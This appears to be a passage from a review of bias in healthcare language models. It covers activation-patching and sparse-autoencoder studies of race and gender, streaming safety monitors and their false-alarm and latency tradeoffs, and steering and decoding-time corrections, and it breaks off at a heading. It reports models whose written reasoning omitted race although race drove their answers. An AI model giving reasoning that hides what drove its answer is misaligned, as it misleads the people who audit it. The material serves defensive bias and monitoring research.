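To explain why a language model wrote "noncompliant", researchers have to experiment on that model. They can apply the deletion method to its input, removing words from the patient's record and measuring how the probability of writing "noncompliant" changes. This could identify the part of the record that prompted the word, but not how the model processed it. To study that processing, researchers look for the places inside the model that represent a patient's gender or race, and change them.

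*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes changing the gender of patients invented by OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by editing the model's internal numbers. When the researchers asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. They then ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male", copied the internal numbers for "Male" from one middle layer, and inserted them where the model was processing the name of the disease. After they doubled the strength of the inserted numbers, every invented patient was a man, and in their example little else about the patient changed. Race was harder to change because the relevant information was spread over early and middle layers.

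The same method can show whether a characteristic represented inside the model affects a medical judgment. The team took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" with "patient", and set the gender inside the model. The model then predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. In a similar test of race, it predicted this risk 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for white ones. The gaps varied considerably between four wordings of the question. When the team instead stated the characteristic in the prompt, the gaps were 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race, so for this question the ordinary counterfactual test found gaps in the same direction with much less effort.

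Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, they looked for the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black. That feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. A tester who swapped only explicit mentions of race might miss this association, because only 4.3% of the patient notes mentioned race.

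The researchers then asked the models whether patients in 500 hospital summaries were at risk of becoming belligerent. Artificially strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the written explanations gave race as a reason, although the prompt required the models to state the patient's race before answering.

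This is striking evidence of a harmful association, but the numbers don't measure how much race matters in normal use. Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the intervention partly because it produced many "yes" answers on a separate sample. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so strengthening it may suggest violence directly as well as suggesting race.

When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black, and turning the feature off reduced this to 46%. But in tasks based on longer clinical texts, turning off all the race-related features the researchers had found changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. A feature that people can easily interpret may therefore explain little of what a model does with a realistic record.

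*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP identifies the features that matter by changing 116 features inside a model. With a linear classifier reading the features, a feature's SHAP share had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect of changing it, but essentially none (−0.05) with the effect's direction. SHAP would thus help only a little in choosing which features to examine, and would not show whether each one makes a biased output more or less likely.

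Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, studied single neurons in three other open models. Their clinical sentences included indirect clues to a patient's background, such as needing a Spanish interpreter. The neurons related to race also represented countries, languages, surnames and, in some cases, slurs. Reversing the effect of the selected neurons changed some biased predictions, but substantial bias remained. This fits Ahsan and colleagues' finding that race is more dispersed than gender. All these experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the largest current models may represent patients differently.

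A much simpler approach is to read the reasoning a model writes before or alongside its answer. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, tested whether biased answers come with biased reasoning. They gave five small open models multiple-choice questions about social groups. For many of these questions, the right answer is that there is not enough information. Biased answers and biased reasoning tended to occur together, but the correlation was below 0.6 for every model and kind of bias.

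The true correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers may be stronger than this. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes, and used another language model, Llama 3 70B, to label the reasoning. Both choices add errors that would probably weaken the measured correlation. Still, this result and the missing mentions of race in Ahsan and Wallace's experiment are good reasons not to treat reasoning that seems unbiased as proof of an unbiased answer.

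Written reasoning does affect the answer, however. When Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, the models' answers generally became less biased, and biased reasoning generally made them more biased. Unbiased reasoning helped less when a different model had written it. Checking the reasoning can therefore be worthwhile even though it doesn't fully explain the answer, but the answer needs to be checked separately.

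## Detecting bias in unfinished text

An explanation can wait until a draft is complete, but a check during generation must judge text whose meaning may still change. Suppose a model has written "This was a difficult". The next word might be "intubation", which describes a procedure, or "patient", which may express a judgment of the person. A detector that sees only these words can at best estimate how likely each continuation is.

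### How the verdict changes

One sentence can turn from neutral to stigmatizing and back again. Here is an invented example about placing a breathing tube:

| Text so far | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|
| This was a difficult | undecided |
| This was a difficult patient | probably stigmatizing |
| This was a difficult patient to intubate | neutral |
| This was a difficult patient to intubate and to reason with | stigmatizing |

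Someone who reads the finished sentence needs only one verdict. A program that checks every prefix produces a new one at each word, and any of them may stop the answer. More checks therefore mean more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prefixes and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops a harmless answer within n checks is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

If a detector has a 0.5% false positive rate per check and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8% over 16 checks and 78% over 300, which is one check per token in an answer of moderate length. The true figures would be lower because neighboring prefixes are almost identical, so errors cluster. But a false positive rate measured on complete drafts is a poor guide to how often the same detector would interrupt a draft in progress.

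Researchers have tried four main designs, which differ in how much text they wait for and whether they assess the words so far or the words likely to follow.

### Scoring each token

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built the Streaming Content Monitor, a separate language model that reads the user's request and the answer so far. It scores each new token from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The team made versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

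Training such a system requires a label for every token, and these labels are hard to get. The researchers collected about 29,000 requests with answers, partly from an existing safety dataset and partly from a model without the usual safety training. A language model labeled each sentence. In the sentences it labeled harmful, a program then marked only content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful.

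This rule is crude. In "This was a difficult patient", it would mark both "difficult" and "patient", so a detector might learn to treat "patient" as suspicious. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a manual inspection that found substantial noise in these labels. Although Ant Group has a competing system, Li and colleagues themselves acknowledge that their labels may miss nuances of harmful content.

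During training, the monitor also learns to judge the complete answer. An additional penalty discourages it from calling an answer harmful while calling every token in it harmless:

penalty = −log(1 − F + F × M)

If the full answer scores 0.9 but its highest-scoring token scores only 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If both score 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. The penalty is meant to make the token scores reflect where an answer is heading. After training, the team removes the part that judges complete answers.

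Li and colleagues compared the monitor with ordinary detectors of the same sizes, which they had trained on complete answers. The scores are macro F1:

| Parameters | Ordinary detector, complete answers | Ordinary detector, prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 7 billion | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

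The monitor did about as well on prefixes as a detector that could read the complete answer. It did better at 7 billion parameters, but that lead probably means little. The largest ordinary detector did worse than the smaller ones even on complete answers, which suggests that its training went badly.

The results in the middle column are a reason for caution about running an existing stigma detector on unfinished notes. On prefixes, the largest ordinary detector found 98% of the harmful answers but also flagged 37% of the harmless ones. With little text to go on, it may have relied on the request. About 99% of the harmful answers were replies to harmful requests, but so were 37% of the harmless answers, so a program that ignored the answers and flagged every harmful request would have almost the same error rates. The monitor must have learned more than that, since it flagged only 2% of harmless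 answers. Relying on the request would not help in clinical drafting, because "Summarize this chart" is a harmless request whether or not the summary is demeaning.

On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens, and it stopped about half of them within the first 10%. But there was plenty to detect early in these answers, because about a third of their words were labeled harmful and those words were spread evenly through the text. If the only demeaning phrase in a discharge summary is in the last paragraph, a token scorer can't detect it before then.

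The delay depends mostly on the size of the second model and on whether it has its own processor. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, which also scores every token with a separate model, made generation take 79% longer on a single graphics processor, according to *AERIC* (2026), a paper on a different kind of monitor.

### Stopping after k flagged tokens

One suspicious token is weak evidence, so Li and colleagues let the operator choose how many it takes to stop an answer. Let cⱼ be the score of token j and θ the cutoff for flagging a token. The program stops at the first token i for which

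Σⱼ₌₁ⁱ 1[cⱼ ≥ θ] ≥ k

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum is the number of flags so far. The flagged tokens need not be next to each other. With invented scores and a cutoff of 0.5, the rule works like this:

| Token | Score | Flags so far | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This | 0.02 | 0 | continue | continue |
| was | 0.02 | 0 | continue | continue |
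| a | 0.03 | 0 | continue | continue |
| difficult | 0.60 | 1 | stop | continue |
| patient | 0.70 | 2 | | continue |
| who | 0.40 | 2 | | continue |
| complains | 0.85 | 3 | | stop |

Now suppose the sentence continues with "to intubate" instead, and these two words score 0.20 and 0.10. The count stays at 2, so the rule with k = 3 lets the sentence finish. The rule with k = 1 stops both versions at "difficult", where neither yet contains anything objectionable. Waiting for three flags gives the right result both times, but a reader of streamed text has already seen "This was a difficult patient who".

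The experiments showed the same tradeoff. As Li and colleagues raised k, precision on harmful answers rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They recommend a small k where missing a harmful answer is especially serious, as in services for children.

This rule fits stigmatizing language poorly because the bias may be in a single word. "Noncompliant" can collect three flags if the tokenizer splits it into three tokens, but only one if it is a single token. The count also never goes down, so false flags add up in long texts. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens, a harmless 300-token note will collect three flags on average, which is enough to stop it. A value of k that suits short chatbot answers may therefore be too low for discharge summaries.

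Some methods make old flags matter less. Kavumba and colleagues require two flags in a row, a rule from Qwen3Guard. This ignores scattered errors, but in the example it would stop both versions at "patient". *AERIC* uses a moving average, where each new average is 0.3 times the latest score plus 0.7 times the previous average. If the average starts at zero and uses the scores in the table, it reaches 0.51 at "complains" but never exceeds 0.35 in the version with "to intubate". A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore stop only the first version.

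### Checking each sentence before display

Waiting for the end of the sentence removes much of the ambiguity. SentGuard, a system by Yu and colleagues, uses a separate model with 4 billion parameters to judge the text each time a chunk is complete. Chunks end at commas, periods, question marks and exclamation marks, so they average about 10 tokens. In the example, SentGuard would judge "This was a difficult patient" only if a punctuation mark followed.

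Its training set contains 7,000 complete conversations and 49,000 partial ones. For each unsafe answer, an annotation marks the earliest sentence with evidence of harm. A prefix counts as unsafe if it includes this sentence and safe otherwise, so the model trains on both safe and unsafe prefixes of the same answer.

On WildGuardTest, a public test set, a version trained only on complete conversations detected 61% of unsafe answers within two chunks. Adding the partial conversations to the training data raised this to 89%.

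Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within two chunks and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point. The false positive rate ranged from 4.5% to 15.2% across the test sets. Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, a much more capable model overall, by prompting it without examples. It detected only 66% of unsafe answers within two chunks and flagged 18% of safe answers. On complete answers, the gap was smaller, with an average F1 of 0.887 for SentGuard and 0.861 for GPT-5.5.

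The early detection figures are probably somewhat too high, because any flag on an answer that ends up unsafe counts as a detection, even if it comes before the harmful part. A detector can therefore succeed just by reacting to a suspicious request or opening. SentGuard also has a third verdict, "uncertain", which counts as a flag in the main results.

SentGuard read between 5% and 27% of an unsafe answer before flagging it, depending on the test set. The added delay is small because the model writes the next chunk during the check. If an answer has m chunks, each check takes D and the model needs w to write a chunk, then

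added delay = (m − 1) × max(0, D − w) + D

In the simulations, an average answer had 16 chunks and each check took 36 milliseconds. At 80 tokens per second, the model needs 125 milliseconds to write a chunk, so every check except the last finishes while the model is writing the next chunk, and the total delay is 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for each check would delay the answer by 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, a check takes slightly longer than writing a chunk, and the total delay grows to about 100 milliseconds. These figures leave out the wait for the first chunk, which a reader sees only after the model has written it and the detector has passed it.

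Clinical notes would need a better way of dividing text. The program that divided the training data makes no exception for abbreviations or decimal numbers, so it would split "Dr. Lee" and "2.5 mg". Notes also contain headings and lists without periods, which might produce very long chunks. Even a complete sentence sometimes gives too little context to detect bias. "She says she took her insulin" is neutral by itself, but followed by "Her glucose suggests otherwise", it casts doubt on her honesty.

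### Forecasting the rest of the answer

The detector of Kavumba and colleagues, called StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the complete answer is likely to be. For a request x and a prefix y₁ … yₜ, the quantity it learns to predict is

V(x, y₁ … yₜ) = E[ J(x, y₁ … yₜ, continuation) ]

J is a judge's score, between 0 and 1, for the completed answer, and E is the average over the continuations a model might write.

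Nobody can list all possible continuations, so the team sampled 16 for each training prefix, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models. A version of Qwen3Guard scored the completed answers, and the average score became the training target. Suppose Qwen3Guard scores an answer 1 if it demeans the patient and 0 otherwise. If 4 of the 16 continuations of "This was a difficult" are demeaning, the target is 0.25. It might rise to 0.63 (10 of 16) when "patient" is added, then fall to 0.06 (1 of 16) when "to intubate" follows. The finished detector estimates this average directly from the prefix, without generating any continuations.

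With forecasts, openings such as "I" or "This" get a low target because most of their continuations are harmless. Labeling every prefix with the verdict on the full answer would be simpler, but it would count these openings as unsafe whenever they began an unsafe answer.

The training requests and answers came from four publicly available safety datasets. To save computation, the researchers sampled continuations only for unsafe requests, because only unsafe requests lead to unsafe answers in these datasets. A hospital could not limit its sampling this way, since demeaning notes come from ordinary requests.

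The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 0.819 on six test sets when it read answers token by token. The best detector of complete answers in the comparison had 0.836, so deciding early lowered F1 only slightly. The false positive rate was 4.5% on harmless answers with vocabulary similar to that of unsafe ones.

Another test used 813 unsafe answers with the first harmful sentence marked. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of them by the end of that sentence and 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. In 91% of these answers, the marked sentence was the opening sentence. The result shows that the detector reacts quickly, but gives little evidence of how it handles answers that only become harmful later.

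The detectors that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters took longer than that to write a token, so a check can usually finish before the next token appears.

Forecasts depend on which model writes the continuations. The detector stopped 93.8% of the unsafe answers on time when a single Llama model wrote all the continuations, and 85.9% when a single Qwen model did. A hospital should therefore sample continuations from the model that drafts its notes. It would also need a reliable judge of stigma, because the detector learns the judge's mistakes.

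Forecasting seems better suited to dangerous instructions than to stigma. Instructions for making a weapon approach the harmful part step by step, so a forecast can rise before the text reaches it, but a demeaning word can come without warning. If 1 in 50 continuations of "The patient" is demeaning, the correct forecast is 0.02, and no sensible cutoff would stop the text there. The forecast would rise only once the word appeared, when a token scorer would also detect it. Where the forecast does rise early, stopping the text can also block harmless continuations, which were 6 of 16 at a forecast of 0.63.

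### Reading the model's internal state

The three designs above need a second model to read the text. But the model that writes the answer has already processed every word of it, and a small classifier called a probe can use the resulting internal numbers, or activations. The simplest probe computes

sₜ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · hₜ + b))

where hₜ is the list of activations for token t at one layer of the network, and w and b are weights learned from labeled examples. This takes one multiplication per activation, which is almost nothing compared with running a second language model.

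Shu, Li and Xue (2026), in *Stop Early, Spend Less*, trained probes of this kind to score every token. Each check takes less than a millisecond. Using activations from a single middle layer, the probe reproduced most of the decisions of a strong separate detector, but the paper describes it as a low-compute substitute that favors speed over accuracy.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives more detailed results for a slightly larger probe, which reads three layers. The probe's training data combine public safety datasets with artificial pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The requests in each pair share much of their vocabulary, so that the probe can't rely on single words. For stigma, a similar pair might be "a difficult extraction" and "a difficult historian".

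The probe learns to score individual tokens from labels that apply to whole answers. In a harmful answer, training gives the most weight to the tokens that already score highest, so a harmless opening has little influence. In a harmless answer, the same weighting lowers the scores of the tokens closest to causing a false alarm. This method doesn't require labels for individual words, which Li and colleagues used.

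On complete answers from eight test sets, the larger of the two main versions had an average F1 of 0.873, compared with 0.860 for the best separate detector. For streaming, the Ant Group team used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). The probe's average AUC was 0.989 for whole answers and 0.948 for single tokens, so it recognized harmful answers slightly better than it located the harmful part. The probe added at most 0.5% to the time needed to write each token. *PlugGuard*, a similar system with 20 million parameters, adds less than half a millisecond per token.

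Those accuracy tests used existing answers. When the model wrote its own, the probe's F1 fell to 0.645. This test was closer to real use, but its score is hard to compare with 0.873 because unsafe answers were rare, which lowers F1, and the labels came from a majority vote of three other detectors.

Probes may also give some early warning of unsafe text. The team took 500 prefixes that were still safe and had the model continue each one eight times. About 2% of the continuations were unsafe for prefixes with the lowest probe scores, compared with 43% for those with the highest. Some of this difference may come from the requests, since the prefixes came from both safe and unsafe conversations.

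A probe needs a model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide. Ant Group used open models, but adapted its system separately to each of 29. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) points out that a probe also inherits the biases of the model it reads and may make more errors for some groups than for others. For example, a probe that relied on the race-related feature Ahsan and Wallace found might score notes about Black patients higher regardless of their wording.

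### From overt harm to subtle wording

These accuracy figures come mainly from tests of openly harmful text. SentGuard's training data cover eight categories: violence, other illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, false political information and copyright violations. Bias and stereotypes fall under "unethical acts", along with threats, extremism and insults, and the main results give no separate figures for each category. The Streaming Content Monitor was trained mostly on replies to harmful requests, and the example Li and colleagues discuss is a guide to poaching. StreamGuard's test sets also focus on dangerous requests and unsafe replies.

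A detector that excels at such text can do badly when the harm depends on context. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B is useful for comparison because both Ant Group and the researchers behind *AERIC* tested it:

| Test set | Kind of harm | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FineHarm, the dataset of Li and colleagues | mostly overt | 0.99 |
| Harmful Advice | bad advice, often in reasonable language | 0.82 |
| DiaSafety | replies that are unsafe because of the conversation | 0.68 |

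The two teams did not compute the scores in exactly the same way, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *AERIC*, a probe designed for less obvious harm, combines a forecast of harm with a score for supportive language, which makes it less likely to flag replies that are emotional but appropriate. It reached 0.86 on Harmful Advice and 0.71 on DiaSafety with one model, and 0.83 and 0.72 with another. The improvement is modest, and on DiaSafety it still ranks more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly.

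None of these results covers stigmatizing language in clinical notes, so SentGuard's 90.5% doesn't show that it would find nine in ten demeaning phrases there.

A first test of these designs on clinical wording would take fairly little work, because Harrigian and colleagues and Landi and colleagues have already labeled thousands of suitable passages, with text on both sides of a listed word. A tester could reveal each passage one word at a time, record when a detector first flags it, and compare that with the label for the full passage. This would show how many words after "difficult" or "claims" a detector needs before its flags are reliable, and how many harmless passages it would interrupt in the meantime. The passages come from clinicians' notes, though, and a model's drafts may be ambiguous in different places.

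## Changing the wording while the model writes

Stopping the answer is a sensible response to instructions for making a weapon, but a hospital that stops a discharge summary at a demeaning word still needs the summary. A program that flags a prefix must therefore get the model to continue differently. It can do this in four main ways:

- block a word, so that the model has to use another
- compare several possible continuations and choose one
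- shift the model's activations
- insert a corrective instruction and let the model continue

Blocking is the simplest method. The program sets the probability of the unwanted word to zero and scales up the probabilities of the other words. Suppose that after "The patient is", a model gives "noncompliant" a probability of 50%, "nonadherent" 30% and "improving" 20%. Blocking "noncompliant" raises the probability of "nonadherent" to 60%, and that word blames the patient almost as much. The other three methods are meant to avoid such substitutes.

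### Choosing among candidate words

*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) uses a second model to judge each word as the first model proposes it. A process reward model scores the steps of a piece of work, not just the result. Researchers first used such models to check solutions to math problems. Here the judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and each word is a step. Earlier guided-decoding methods, such as FUDGE and GeDi, adjusted token probabilities directly, but Raheem's method needs only the text.

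The judge gives each word two scores from 0 to 1. One measures fairness in context, and the other, called utility, measures fluency. (Raheem calls the first a "bias score", although 1 means completely fair.) The program combines them:

score = α × fairness + (1 − α) × utility

When the program chooses between candidates, α is 0.6, so fairness counts slightly more. Raheem tested three procedures:

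- In Best-of-N, the model proposes several words and the program keeps the one with the highest combined score.
- In Sequential, the model proposes one word. If its fairness is too low, the judge explains the problem, for example that the word implies surgeons are men, and the model tries again. The program keeps the best word.
- In Constitutional, the model checks its own word against eight written principles and revises it if necessary.

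The first test used 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences with a blank, written to invite stereotypes. These are the English results for two of the four models:

| Procedure | GPT-4o-mini: fairness | GPT-4o-mini: utility | Llama 3.2 3B: fairness | Llama 3.2 3B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Best-of-N | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Sequential | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
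| Constitutional | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

Sequential had the highest fairness score for every model in both languages. Best-of-N slightly lowered the English fairness scores of all three small models. Raheem attributes this to small models generating nearly identical candidates. That could explain why the scores didn't rise, but not why they fell, so part of the drop is probably noise.

In the second test, the models continued ten English prompts by 20 words each. Sequential and Constitutional raised GPT-4o-mini's fairness score from 0.46 to about 0.65. One prompt describes nurses looking to a new surgeon. The unmodified model continued with "him" and scored 0.30, while Sequential produced "her" and scored 1.00. This prompt alone accounts for 0.07 of the average improvement. In a medical note, unlike a story, only one of these pronouns would be correct. The small models often became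 incoherent when the program intervened word by word, and Llama's utility score fell as low as 0.14. Raheem suggests judging whole sentences instead, which would probably also suit clinical notes better.

The extra computation is considerable. For GPT-4o-mini, the average number of calls per word was:

| Procedure | Calls to the writing model | Calls to the judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
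| Best-of-N | 3.00 | 1.65 | 4.65 |
| Sequential | 1.08 | 1.15 | 2.23 |
| Constitutional | 2.65 | 1.40 | 4.05 |
| Sequential with a first check | 2.21 | 0.51 | 2.72 |

Best-of-N would need only one call to the writing model if the program could read the model's top candidates directly. In the last row, the writing model first checks whether each word could be biased, and the full procedure runs only on the words it flags. This more than halved the calls to the judge but raised the total number of calls. The effect also depends on the model, since GPT-4o-mini flagged 13% of words and Gemma 3 flagged 95%. Even with Sequential, a 300-word note would need about 345 calls to the judge, which would take nearly three minutes at half a second each.

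### Why utility needs its own score

The least biased continuation can be the wrong one. Suppose that a patient with diabetes has missed two weeks of insulin because she couldn't afford it, and that a program chooses between three sentences for her note. (The scores are invented, and utility here means how well the sentence conveys what the next doctor needs.)

| Candidate | Fairness | Utility | Combined score, α = 0.6 |
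|---|---|---|---|
| She is noncompliant with insulin. | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| She missed two weeks of insulin because of its cost. | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| She has diabetes treated with insulin. | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

A program that scored sentences only on fairness would choose the third sentence, which leaves out the missed doses. The next doctor might then conclude that the prescribed dose is too low and raise it, which could cause dangerously low blood sugar once the patient takes all of it. The combined score selects the second sentence if α is below about 0.87.

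Raheem's definition of utility would not prevent this mistake. All three sentences are fluent, so each would get a utility of 1 and the third would win by 1.00 to 0.94. A clinical judge would have to compare each candidate with the patient's record. If the model never proposed the second sentence, the third would win even with the utility scores in the table. A minimum utility score would protect needed facts better than a weighted sum, because the program could reject all the candidates and request more.

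### Correcting the reasoning before the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning first, a program can intervene before the answer exists. Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, insert a message about the suspected stereotype, but only after enough evidence has accumulated. A judge model scores each reasoning step from 0 (relies only on stated evidence) to 1 (relies only on a stereotype). The program keeps a running total:

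Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + bₜ − k)

Here bₜ is the score of step t, and k is an allowance that the program subtracts at every step so that a few low scores don't add up. The program makes a correction when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. In one of the paper's examples, k is 0.4, h is 0.6, and the first two steps both score 1. The total is 0.6 after the first step, which does not exceed h, and 1.2 after the second, so the program inserts the message and the model reaches the right answer. With these settings, one step alone can never trigger a correction, however biased it is, so a hospital would need a lower threshold to catch a single demeaning sentence.

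Kim and colleagues tested this on BBQ, a standard set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Each scenario has an ambiguous version, where the right answer is that there is not enough information, and a clear version that states the facts. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 252 ambiguous and 252 clear questions. The fixed schedule, which inserts a general reminder every few steps regardless of what the model has written, is the study's closest equivalent to always correcting.

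| Policy | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | Corrections per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never correct | 92.1% | 94.0% | 0 |
| Fixed schedule | 82.9% | 95.2% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 90.1% | 95.2% | 0.33 |
| Adaptive, independent judge | 89.7% | 93.7% | 0.16 |

Adaptive correction was clearly better than the fixed schedule on the clear questions, but its message was also more specific, so the timing may not explain all of the difference. It was not clearly better than no correction. With GPT-4o-mini as its own judge, the model answered three more ambiguous questions correctly than it did without correction, but five fewer clear ones. With an independent judge, it did slightly worse than without correction on both kinds. Correction can't help much when a model is rarely biased on the test. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much weaker model, had more room to improve, and adaptive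 correction raised its accuracy on ambiguous questions from about 58% to 69%, but lowered it on clear ones from about 72% to 65%.

The study did not test post-hoc correction. For comparison, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, let a model finish many chains of reasoning, scored every step for fairness, and gave the fairer chains more weight in a vote on the answer. When models predicted whether defendants would reoffend, this reduced the gap in false positives between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% without reducing accuracy. The tasks differ too much to say which approach is better. Generating many complete answers takes a lot of computation, but adaptive correction also adds some, since a judge call at each step roughly doubled the total number of calls for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 5.1 to 10.1 per question.

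Kim and colleagues also tried a signal that needs less computation and no judge: how much more probable the stereotyped answer is than "not enough information". Using this signal improved accuracy on ambiguous questions for all six open models tested, but reduced it on clear questions for five of them. Across the clear questions, it turned 3,112 correct answers into wrong ones and fixed only 761 wrong ones. In one case, the text said that a son had previously been caught drinking and driving. The model correctly relied on that fact, but the signal flagged it as a stereotype about young people, and the correction changed the answer to "not enough information". Clinical records contain many true facts that match a stereotype, such as daily opioid use by a patient with sickle cell disease, so a similar signal could remove important information from a note.

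Reasoning can also introduce bias into software. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues asked models to write programs that rank job applicants, college applicants or patients. The medical programs were the most biased, and 54% of them treated groups differently even when the model reasoned first. The team's detector adds a sentence to the reasoning stating that it is biased, and measures the probability the model assigns to that sentence. If the probability is high, another model rewrites the reasoning before the first one writes code. The detector had an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for a keyword search. Rewriting cut the share of biased programs from 56% to 9% with almost no change in code quality, although the quality score mainly reflects coding errors and style. On 32 tasks from another source, the share fell only from 60% to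 54%, so the method may depend heavily on the kind of task it was trained on.

### Shifting the model's activations

Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model instead of its text. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, first train a probe at one middle layer to estimate whether the model is about to give a biased answer. They then compute a steering vector from 110 pairs of BBQ prompts. The prompts in a pair contain the same question but end with different answers. For example, one question is whether a 58-year-old or a 28-year-old forgot a meeting. The biased prompt ends by choosing the 58-year-old, and the unbiased one ends with "Not enough information". The vector is the average difference in activations:

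v = average of [h(unbiased) − h(biased)]

If the probe estimates that the current activations h are more likely biased than not, the program replaces them with h + v. Otherwise it leaves them alone. This condition made a large difference to accuracy on BBQ:

| Model | No steering | Steering every answer | Steering only when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
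| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |

These gains are probably overstated, because the probe's training data also came from BBQ and seem to include most of the test questions. In open-ended text, GPT-4's rating of stereotyping fell for all six models tested, but by only 0.2 to 6.1 points on a scale of 100. General knowledge scores barely changed, which is reassuring about false alarms. But the probe had also trained on questions from one of the knowledge tests, so it may rarely have triggered the steering. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how active steering affects an answer.

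*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested FairSteer on hospital discharge summaries. The test used Llama 3.1 8B to classify whether each patient had one of 16 diseases. Changing only the patient's gender often changed the model's answer, in 54% of cases for hypertension. FairSteer corrected 11.0% of the model's errors but turned 1.5% of its correct answers into errors. Because correct answers were far more common than errors, the net gain was only 19 correct answers.

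Sakib and colleagues' own method gained 146 on the same documents. It tracks how the model's preference for "yes" or "no" develops from layer to layer, then strengthens the preference, opposes it or leaves it alone accordingly. When the method corrected every document instead, the share of correct "yes" answers that it made wrong rose from 0.1% to 6.4%. With the selective version, changing the gender still changed 38% of the answers about hypertension. The method works only for questions with a fixed set of answers, so it can't steer the wording of a note.

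### When steering removes content

A steered model can look less biased simply because it answers fewer questions. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show how this happens with BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions:

bias score = A × (2B − 1)

A is the share of questions for which the model names a person or group instead of choosing "unknown", and B is the share of those answers that match the stereotype. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.7, the score is 0.36. If steering halves A but leaves B unchanged, the score halves even though the model favors the stereotype as strongly as before.

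Choosing "unknown" more often improves answers to ambiguous questions but is harmful when the text contains the answer. Steering changed the answer to "unknown" for 20.8% of 1,500 clear questions. A clinical equivalent would be a note that calls the reason for missed doses unclear when the record shows the patient couldn't afford them. The effect was strong in Qwen models, but Llama 3.2 3B became less biased while still answering almost as often, so a hospital would have to test the model it uses.

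FairSteer may have the same side effect, since its example pair contrasts a stereotyped answer with "Not enough information". The vector could partly represent declining to answer, which would help explain why steering every answer lowered accuracy for some models.

Stronger steering generally lowers accuracy more. In *DSO* (2025), the strongest setting reduced bias most in a model that interprets images, but it also lowered accuracy on unambiguous cases by 16 percentage points. A milder setting reduced bias without lowering accuracy. The results also depend on the examples used to build the vector. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), pairs that simply flipped a characteristic reduced unfairness most but also lowered accuracy most. Pairs written by a language model reduced unfairness less, with little or no loss of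 accuracy.

### Grading by models and by people

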